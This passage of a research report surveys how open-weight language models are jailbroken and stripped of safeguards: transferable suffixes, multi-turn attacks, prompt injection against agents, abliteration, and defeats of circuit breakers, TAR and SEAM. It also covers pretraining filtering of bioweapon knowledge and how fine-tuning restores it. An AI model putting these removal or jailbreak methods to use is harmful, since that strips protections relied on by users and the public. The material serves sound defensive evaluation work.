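| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

The researchers suspected that the suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They also noticed that as the software kept improving a suffix for the open models, the suffix worked more often on other models at first and then less often, a sign that it had become too specific to the open models.

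Later work explains in more detail why suffixes transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the property of a suffix that mattered most was how far it pushed a model's internal activity away from the refusal direction. Such a suffix does roughly what abliteration does, but through the input instead of the weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that text jailbreaks for models that also accept images worked best on other models built on the same family of language model.

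### Transfer to newer models

Luo and Han compared jailbreaks optimized on open models with two kinds that don't need any model's weights. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer, with no attack and with the best attack of each kind.

| Kind of attack | Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized on open models | 15 | 7% → 16% | 5% → 44% |
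| Templates that disguise the request | 36 | 8% → 98% | 6% → 60% |
| Prompts written by another AI model | 80 | 11% → 87% | 9% → 17% |

The attacks had different numbers of attempts, so the rows are not strictly comparable, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Even so, the 2023 method had lost most of its effectiveness. It raised GPT-4o's compliance rate from 7% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 4 complied less often with the suffix (2%) than without it (5%). The 44% for Claude came from one attack, and the other four in its group did no better than plain requests. Gradients may not explain that attack's success either. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, classifies it as needing only a second model to practice on and queries to its target.

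*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested newer closed models against prompt injection, a related attack in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The researchers optimized the hidden instructions on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept the cases that worked. The attacks then succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on the much larger Qwen3-32B. Among the closed models, they succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

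*JailBound* (2026) reports much stronger transfer. Prompts optimized on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on average 17.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% against GPT-5.1 and 47.5% against Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these successes could be requests that the models would have answered without an attack, since the rate at which models do so varies widely between test sets. The closed models in these tests also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result is a reason not to treat transfer as solved.

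Results from a public prompt injection competition suggest that attacks transfer better when they were developed against a model that is harder to fool. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. An attack on an easily fooled model may exploit a weakness that stronger models don't share. If so, an open-weight model with unusually robust refusals would be more useful for developing attacks on closed models, although the competition did not test this.

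Jailbreak images have consistently transferred poorly between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found partial transfer only between models that started from the same weights. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 gave harmful answers 24% to 26% of the time when attacked with images optimized on an open model with seven billion parameters, compared with 24% with no attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% with no attack to between 16% and 20%. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to the difference in size between the models, but they lacked the computing power to test a larger open one.

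### Who still needs a jailbreak?

A person running their own copy of a model rarely looks for jailbreaks, because abliteration is quick and leaves a model that answers most harmful requests without special wording. By contrast, Hofer and colleagues' gradient search took about an hour and a half on a data-center processor to attack a four-billion-parameter model on a single task. A version meant to work across many tasks took almost 22 hours.

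The added risk falls on businesses that serve an open-weight model to the public. An attacker can download the same model, search for a jailbreak in private and send the business only the working prompt. The business then sees no failed attempts in its monitoring.

An attacker who wants dangerous information can get it from an altered copy of the model on their own computer. Jailbreaking the business's copy is useful for what that copy is connected to, such as customer records or the ability to send email, so agents are the more serious case. When Hofer and colleagues had the weights of the model running an agent, their gradient search got the agent to carry out the attacker's instructions in 23% to 24% of trials. The victim of such an attack is the agent's user, who may not know that others can practice attacks on the same model.

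A business can reduce this risk by making its copy of the model different from the public one. *Snare* (2026) describes a small low-rank add-on to a model's weights, the same kind that people use to remove refusals. Suffixes found on the original model almost never worked on the protected one. This result comes from the developers' own test of an add-on designed for this purpose, so ordinary fine-tuning on a business's own documents may not protect a model as well.

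Closed models face a smaller risk, which depends on how closely they resemble a published model. The results within the Qwen family suggest that a company could make its closed model somewhat easier to jailbreak by publishing a smaller model from the same family. But Hofer and colleagues' transfer test started only from Qwen, so it can't show how much a published Gemma model would help someone attack Gemini.

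### Jailbreaks that need no gradients

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the networking company Cisco attacked eight open-weight models without using their weights. They compared single prompts with conversations in which an automated attacker adjusted its approach over several turns. The attacker might start with innocent questions and gradually move toward the forbidden subject, or split a request into harmless-looking parts. Single prompts succeeded 13.1% of the time on average, and conversations 64.2%.

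The attacks succeeded in 92.8% of the conversations with Mistral Large 2, 87% with Llama 3.3 70B and 39.7% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Google's Gemma 3 1B had the lowest rate, 25.9%, although it was no better than average on single prompts. Chang and colleagues attribute the differences largely to developers' priorities. Meta, for example, tells businesses that they are "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral says its model has no moderation mechanisms. A business that expects a downloaded model to resist jailbreaks without added safeguards may therefore have misunderstood what the developer was offering.

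Cisco sells the product that ran these tests and recommends buying that kind of protection. An AI judge decided which attacks had succeeded, and the researchers warn that it counted some failures as successes and some successes as failures. They tested no closed models, so their results can't show that open models are easier to jailbreak through conversation. The results do show that an attacker can often get past an open model's refusals through conversation alone, a method also available to users of closed models.

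In some direct comparisons, gradient-based attacks did worse than other attacks. Hofer and colleagues also tried an attack in which one AI model writes prompts, reads the target's responses and revises the prompts. It succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, nearly twice as often as the gradient search, and took less than half as long for a single task. It could also attack GPT-5 directly, but succeeded in only about 5% of trials. Its best version succeeded on 30% of the GPT-5 test cases at least once in four attempts.

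In another test, random suggestions replaced the gradient's, and the rest of the search stayed the same. The random version did at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time compared with 25% for the gradient version. It still scored each change using the model's exact probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't reveal. Much of the benefit of holding the weights may therefore come from that scoring and from unlimited private attempts, and the gradient may add little.

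Only six of the 34 jailbreak methods that Xu and colleagues list require full access to the target model's weights. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and found people more effective than software. On a selected set of defended systems, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

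### What defenders gain

Defenders need gradients too. In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. The goal is

$$\min_\theta \max_s L(\theta, s),$$

where $L$ is large when the model complies with a harmful request accompanied by the text $s$. The inner step searches for the worst $s$, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. A developer can do this with a closed model as well, since it always has its own weights. Publishing them allows everyone else to do it.

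*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary Mistral 7B chat model with a version that other researchers had trained to resist the 2023 suffix attack. The attack succeeded 88.7% of the time on the ordinary model and 7.8% of the time on the trained version. But prompts written by another AI model still jailbroke the trained version 60% to 69% of the time. It also scored lower for conversation quality, 6.0 compared with 7.6, although the two models differed in other parts of their training.

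The same researchers proposed circuit breakers as a defense that wouldn't depend on anticipating particular attacks. It targets the internal activity that accompanies a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. If $h$ is the original model's activity and $h'$ is the activity of the model in training, the method lowers two losses:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\bigl(0, \cos(h, h')\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert h - h' \rVert.$$

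The cosine is 1 when two activities point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. On harmful text, training therefore pushes the new activity away from the old until the two are unrelated, and the model can no longer continue coherently. On harmless text, the second loss keeps the activity as it was. Averaged over nine attacks and a test with no attack, the rate of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of ability.

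These results did not hold when researchers designed attacks around the defense. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) retested both models with a stronger version of one of the original attacks. This attack optimizes the numbers that represent the input inside the model, without requiring them to correspond to real words. The developers had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for their version. Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% on both models and on three models without the defense.

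Nobody can type such an input into a chatbot, so that result concerns people who hold the weights, and they have easier options. A later test by Nasr and colleagues is more relevant to a business. They trained an AI model to write ordinary text prompts by rewarding the ones that worked, and it also succeeded against circuit breakers 100% of the time. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could fail, not how much effort that would take, so circuit breakers may still stop a casual attacker.

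The researchers tested 12 defenses and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. They conclude that training on a fixed collection of known attacks doesn't work. They say adversarial training has a good record only when it searches for new attacks throughout training, and that even then it protects only against the kinds of attack it searches for. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tries to widen that range by disturbing the model's internal activity during training, so that the developer doesn't have to find a text that causes each failure.

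Detectors have done only slightly better. Nasr and colleagues beat three out of four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, with an attack that could see the detectors' confidence scores. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports better results for its detector, which caught an average of 85% of suffix attacks on Llama 2 that the detector's own developers had designed to evade it. That figure needs an independent test, because outsiders have often found defenses to be much weaker than their developers reported.

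Public weights make it easier for outsiders to test defenses. Schwinn and Geisler thanked the developers of circuit breakers for releasing their code and trained models, which made the defense considerably easier to check. Their first results appeared in July 2024, a month after the original paper. Outsiders can also test closed systems by sending them prompts, as Nasr and colleagues did with one of Google's detectors. But this kind of testing depends on the provider for access, and outsiders can't examine the model's internal activity to find out why a defense failed.

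## Can safeguards be trained to survive tampering?

Safeguards can be trained to survive tampering, but so far only to a limited extent. Several research groups have trained models to keep their safeguards during fine-tuning on harmful data, and the best of these models keep them for a few hundred steps (a step is one update to the weights, computed from a batch of examples). Ordinary refusal training fails after a handful of steps. However, the added resistance often reduces the model's general ability, and it can disappear when an outsider changes a detail of the test. Running several hundred steps also takes little compute.

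### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Adversarial training against jailbreaks searches for text that breaks the model. TAR instead simulates a person who fine-tunes the model, and adjusts the weights so that the fine-tuning fails. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering, and then solves

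$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\bigl[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $a$ for a simulated attack drawn from a collection $A$, and $a(\theta)$ for the weights an attacker would have after fine-tuning. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks. The dataset $D_{\text{TR}}$ is text on the dangerous subject, and the loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model is still useless on that subject. The dataset $D_{\text{retain}}$ is ordinary text, and the loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model still handles it well. The coefficients $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set how much each goal counts.

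In each cycle, the training software copies the current weights and runs an inner loop, which fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then computes the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ on the copy, which shows how to change the copy's weights to make the attack less successful. The software applies that change to the original weights, together with a correction from the ordinary text, and discards the copy. This completes one turn of the outer loop. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 turns for dangerous knowledge.

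Applying the copy's gradient to the original is a shortcut that avoids tracing every step of the attack backwards, as an exact calculation would require. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose the simulated attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.6. If a value lower than 2.6 would reduce $L_{\text{TR}}$, TAR lowers the original 2.0, on the assumption that a new attack would again add about 0.6.

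The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. The researchers first tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, but the model learned to make the error explode during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They then rewarded high entropy, where the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over the possible next tokens and is in effect guessing. With this loss, the model eventually learned to resist the simulated attacks from start to finish.

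The second term protects ordinary ability and has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2.$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual prediction error on an ordinary text $x$. The other part measures how far the model's internal activity $h_\theta(x)$ has drifted from $h_0(x)$, its activity before this training began. Without such a term, the problem would be trivial, because a developer could prevent misuse by overwriting the weights with noise, which would also make the model useless.

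### What TAR resisted and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions ask for expert knowledge close to weapons work, not for the hazardous details, and random guessing scores 25%. The researchers attacked the biosecurity version in 26 ways and the other two in 24. The attacks differed in their data, settings and how much of the model they trained, and most lasted 500 steps. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge. The scores after attack are averages.

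| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | General knowledge, no safeguard → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, RMU lost nearly all of its effect under attack, while TAR kept most of its effect. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the average overstates how well any defense works. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against methods that train a small add-on instead of the whole model, and against some learning rates not used in its training. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few developers would accept that loss in a model that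 has to compete with others.

TAR did much less for refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3, even before any attack. A model with circuit breakers resisted jailbreaks well before fine-tuning, but afterward they succeeded 84.8% of the time, more often than against the ordinary model.

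Tamirisa and colleagues once claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, according to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), who tested it for *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In the version of the TAR paper published at a conference in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim "hundreds of steps", and in the current text they thank five of the testers for useful discussions.

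### Unlearning, noise and self-destruction

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. Some methods raise the model's prediction error on text about the subject. Others, including RMU, scramble the internal activity that such text produces. In both cases, the developer also trains on ordinary text to limit damage to the model's other abilities. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone the effects of the leading methods. This suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it, because teaching a model an unfamiliar subject should take far longer.

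Rosati and colleagues proposed representation noising, or RepNoise, in 2024. It trains a model so that its activity on harmful questions looks like random noise at every layer, which is meant to remove the information an attacker's fine-tuning would need to restore harmful behavior. They reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that fine-tuning at high learning rates could defeat the protection.

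A self-destructing model responds to harmful fine-tuning by getting worse at everything else. Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 for an older type of language model. A recent version for chat models, called SEAM, comes from Wang and colleagues (2025). Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. A fine-tuning step toward harmful answers moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and so changes the error on ordinary answers by about

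$$-\eta \, g_h \cdot g_b.$$

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes $g_h \cdot g_b$ negative and the whole expression positive. Each step the attacker takes toward harmful answers then raises the error on ordinary ones. If the method works, the attacker ends up with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests but has lost the ability to answer them usefully.

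### What outsiders found

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise and TAR mostly under conditions that the developers had said these safeguards could withstand. For RepNoise, they used the released model and the original code, data and settings. They changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled at random, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected model. The original paper's figures fell within the range of the new runs, but they came from a single fixed order.

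Chance favors the attacker here, who can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result. Suppose that an attack breaks a defense in one run out of five, independently each time. Someone who runs it ten times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

TAR failed in the same way. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original paper, each 1,000 steps long, on the version of the model that its developers had asked them to use. Changing the random seed was enough to break the defense. The published paper claims that TAR resists fewer than 1,000 steps, but the claim at the time was 5,000.

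Other small changes also made the defenses much less effective. Qi and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning with different software, altered its settings slightly, and changed the format of the test questions. Changing the format does not tamper with the model, so if that alone raises its score on a dangerous subject, the model already had the knowledge and the first test failed to detect it. The group did not test TAR's refusal version because its developers had reported only a marginal benefit.

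Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defenses, including TAR, and applied each to three models. None held against full-strength attacks. Their version of TAR reduced the average harmfulness score after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The model that TAR's developers released did somewhat better. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 below the unprotected model's, but it answered only about 18% of questions correctly on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the original. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

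Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) also found a severe loss of ability. Their *TamperTest* measures a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, and combines the results into one score,

$$\int_0^T \text{safety}(t) \times \text{capability}(t)\, dt,$$

where $t$ is the step, $T$ the length of the attack, safety the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability its average on three general tests. Multiplying the two means that a model can't earn a high score by forgetting everything. TAR came last of 11 models. Its safety was 0.92 over the attack but its capability only 0.14, and its combined score was about 0.15, compared with 0.316 for an ordinary Llama model of similar size. The best of the defended models scored 0.321. With only 100 questions per test, that is indistinguishable from no defense.

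Casper and colleagues conclude that papers introducing a defense often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that tests by other researchers support only "several hundred steps". The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because each step can use many examples. Qi and colleagues used 32 or 64 examples per step in their fine-tuning attacks on TAR, so 300 steps would involve between 9,600 and 19,200 examples. The more serious problem is that the claims failed when outsiders repeated the developers' own attacks. Casper and colleagues think that training against a wider range of attacks, or starting during pretraining, might help. They also say there may be a limit to how deeply any method applied after pretraining can remove what a model has learned.

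### Tampering without training

All of these defenses assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests attacks that require no training. It covers three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining; and a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructing safeguard. One kind of attack combined a malicious system prompt with a compliant opening that the attacker wrote for the model's answer. The other deleted the refusal direction. Both require fewer resources than fine-tuning, and the paper reports substantial increases in harmful answers. Safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning remained brittle against these attacks.

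In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three sets of harmful prompts. The SEAM version gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the prompts in any set. After abliteration, the share rose to between 73% and 96%, again counting the best of 96 attempts. Ten attempts, chosen in advance using other prompts, achieved on average about 85% of the full effect across both defenses.

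SEAM fails because its defense is triggered by moving the weights along the gradient for harmful answers. Abliteration never computes that gradient, and a compliant opening doesn't change the weights at all. Used alone, the opening had little effect on the larger SEAM model, but adding it to abliteration raised the success rate from 41% to 80% on a SEAM model with three billion parameters.

TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much. On one set of prompts, abliteration raised harmful answers from 5% to 26%, compared with 85% for a model with no added defense. On another set, Kuo and colleagues report both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack. Their TAR model also answered 29% of that set before the attack, whereas the ordinary Llama model answered 7%. Some of TAR's apparent resistance could reflect lost ability, since a damaged model gives fewer answers that a judge would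 rate harmful.

Adding simulated abliteration to the training, as Kuo and colleagues did, reduced the success of abliteration, supplied openings and the two combined by 10% to 20%. This is useful, but Casper and colleagues list several other kinds of tampering that nobody has yet tried systematically against these defenses, such as deleting parts of the model or merging it with another.

### How much can removal be made to cost?

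A defense that eventually fails may still be worth having if it makes removal expensive, but current defenses don't. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model resists thousands of training steps, an attacker may be able to run them in minutes for tens of dollars. Suitable training data might be harder to get than computing time, but they consider it unclear whether this would delay an attacker for long.

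There is also a ceiling on what any defense can achieve. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can undo the defense, train a substitute or use a different model that lacks the defense, and will choose whichever is cheapest:

$$C = \min(C_{\text{undo}},\; C_{\text{train}},\; C_{\text{other}}).$$

However hard a safeguard is to remove, an attacker never needs to spend more than it would cost to train an unprotected model from scratch. For this reason, Tamirisa and colleagues consider only attackers who spend much less than the original pretraining cost.

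Current defenses are far below this ceiling. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps, with 64 texts per step and 2,000 tokens per text, processes 128 million tokens. Pretraining the same model on one trillion tokens processes nearly 8,000 times as many, with roughly the same amount of computation per token. The ceiling also falls over time, as processors get cheaper and developers find ways to train equally good models with less computation. A defense that was too expensive to undo at release might be affordable to undo a few years later.

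For most models, the difficulty of switching to another model probably matters most. If a comparable open-weight model has only ordinary refusal training, an attacker can download that one and remove its refusals with abliteration for a few dollars. A strong defense on a single model therefore protects little unless the model is clearly more capable than the unprotected alternatives or other developers adopt the defense too.

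Also, only the first person to remove the safeguard has to pay for it, if that person shares the result. Raising the cost from $20 to $2,000 might deter a person acting alone, but it would hardly deter the volunteers who compete to publish altered versions of popular models. A terrorist could wait for one of them to finish, so a barrier of this size delays misuse only until the first good altered copy appears.

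A safeguard that a determined attacker can remove would still be worth having against accidents. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents isn't trying to defeat the safeguard and won't repeat the run until the safeguard fails. Hossain and colleagues found some encouraging results under conditions closer to this, with at most 64 fine-tuning steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. After they tuned one defense, Booster, against this weaker attack, the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Another defense, an extension of circuit breakers, reduced the harmfulness score after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26 with almost no loss of knowledge, although it did nothing against deliberate attacks.

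A modest barrier could also matter for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, if the people who want it lack the skill or data to recover it from the model and nobody who can recover it publishes the result. In either case, the barrier must do little damage to the model's other abilities, and TAR does too much.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe such limited protection the way makers of safes do. A TL-15 burglary rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. Developers could likewise report the kinds of tampering a model has withstood, the number of steps and amount of data used in each attack, and how many times testers repeated it. Companies could use these claims when choosing a model to fine-tune, and other researchers could check them.

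## Does keeping dangerous knowledge out of training work better?

Keeping dangerous factual knowledge out of training works better than adding safeguards afterward. The method, called pretraining data filtering, removes documents on a dangerous subject before a model is first trained, so the model never learns the subject well. In the main study of the method, filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But someone who already has suitable documents could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing time. Filtering also does little about dispositions such as toxicity, and researchers don't yet know whether it can remove skill at cyberattacks without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

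### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI and AISI, wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of pretraining data. A pretraining dataset contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and checking each one with a large AI model would be expensive. The researchers therefore used a cheap check on every document and a better one on the doubtful ones.

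The researchers began with 24,453 scientific papers on risky areas of biology and had an AI model extract technical terms that rarely appear in general text. Software then searched every training document for these terms and kept the roughly 91% of documents that contained fewer than two. This search runs on ordinary processors.

The rest went to a small classifier that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labeled examples of risky biology, general biology and unrelated text. If $k(x)$ is the number of listed terms in document $x$, and $p(x)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the document is dangerous, the software removes the document when

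$$k(x) \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad p(x) > \tau.$$

A public health leaflet, for example, may contain several listed terms but stay in the data because the classifier gives it a low score. O'Brien and colleagues mostly set the threshold $\tau$ at about 0.01, which removes a lot of harmless biology in order to miss little that is dangerous. At 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the main pretraining documents.

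Removing documents leaves less text to train on, so the researchers repeated some of the remaining text. In one version, they instead added documents that the word search had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of science about the same. They then trained each model from scratch. The version of the filter that needed the most computation used 0.83% as much as training the model, including compiling the word list and training the classifier.

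### What the filtered models knew

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens in a main phase, then on 50 billion in a final phase with more instructional and specialized text. The "strong" filter removed every document that the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak" filter was the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

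O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. They found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so they used two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other AI models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

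| Filter | Biological threats, options shown | Biological threats, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, their advantage over guessing was between 42% and 50% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Filtering hardly changed their general ability.

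The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. For comparison, they added circuit breakers to the unfiltered model, with and without adversarial training. Before the attack, these safeguards had worked about as well as filtering, and better on the test with options shown. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards of this kind.

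Filtering was also harder to undo by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not raise the filtered models' scores on biological threats. A business that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by mistake.

These models are much weaker than the ones people now download. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology questions, and they did not turn any of the models into chat assistants. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows facts, and someone would need more than facts to make a weapon.

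### Putting the knowledge back

An attacker can restore missing knowledge by training the model on it. One of O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning runs would take about ten hours on a single data-center processor and cost about $50, according to an estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The attack used about one token for every 1,800 used in pretraining.

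Suitable text could cost far more. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy cost more than $200,000 to create, including its test questions, and its material is fairly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues think a dangerous collection could be much harder to assemble because it takes expertise. They admit that nobody knows how good such a collection would have to be.

This obstacle disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues showed this with protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from words. They removed viral proteins from a public database and trained models with up to three billion parameters on the rest. The largest filtered model became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but stayed about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost at most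 about $80.

The filter also worked unevenly. It mostly worsened predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and barely affected those for the influenza family. An average over all viruses would therefore have overstated the protection against flu.

An attacker can sometimes supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about a text on a subject left out of their training data. An AI agent with a search tool can find such texts by itself.

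O'Brien and colleagues reply that when a search can find the information, the person could have searched too, so the model adds little. This is a good answer for a single fact, but a weaker one for work that involves finding, comparing and applying many documents, which is what people use agents for.

Circuit breakers partly closed this gap by making models resist answering even when given the abstract. Combining them with filtering gave the best results across the attacks, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. Because a filtered model can still use information it is given, a company serving a closed model could provide the filtered model to everyone and give only vetted users access to a database of the missing documents.

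### Weaker results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's researchers got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filter targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. The company describes this as a reduction of 33%, because it measures the accuracy above guessing:

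$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

Filtering caused no significant drop in harmless abilities. But even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of these subjects, so there was not much to remove. The team left tests of resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

The study also shows how a filter can fail unnoticed. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on artificial documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best. But when they used it as a second check behind a smaller classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained with no filter. They discovered this only by training models on the filtered data, and they suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

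OpenAI reported that cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training had almost no effect. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, say the company filtered out hazardous material with the filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After further training to stop both models from refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests.

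Halving a dataset leaves about ten of every 20 documents that explain a technique, which may be plenty for a large model. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove all such documents and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. The tests also differed. OpenAI's included practical tasks that draw on general biology and reasoning, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, while O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested specific facts.

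The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, which could have hidden a small effect. The comparison tests only the halving, so it doesn't show how much the filter for hazardous documents achieved. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation this took, which makes such results hard to compare.

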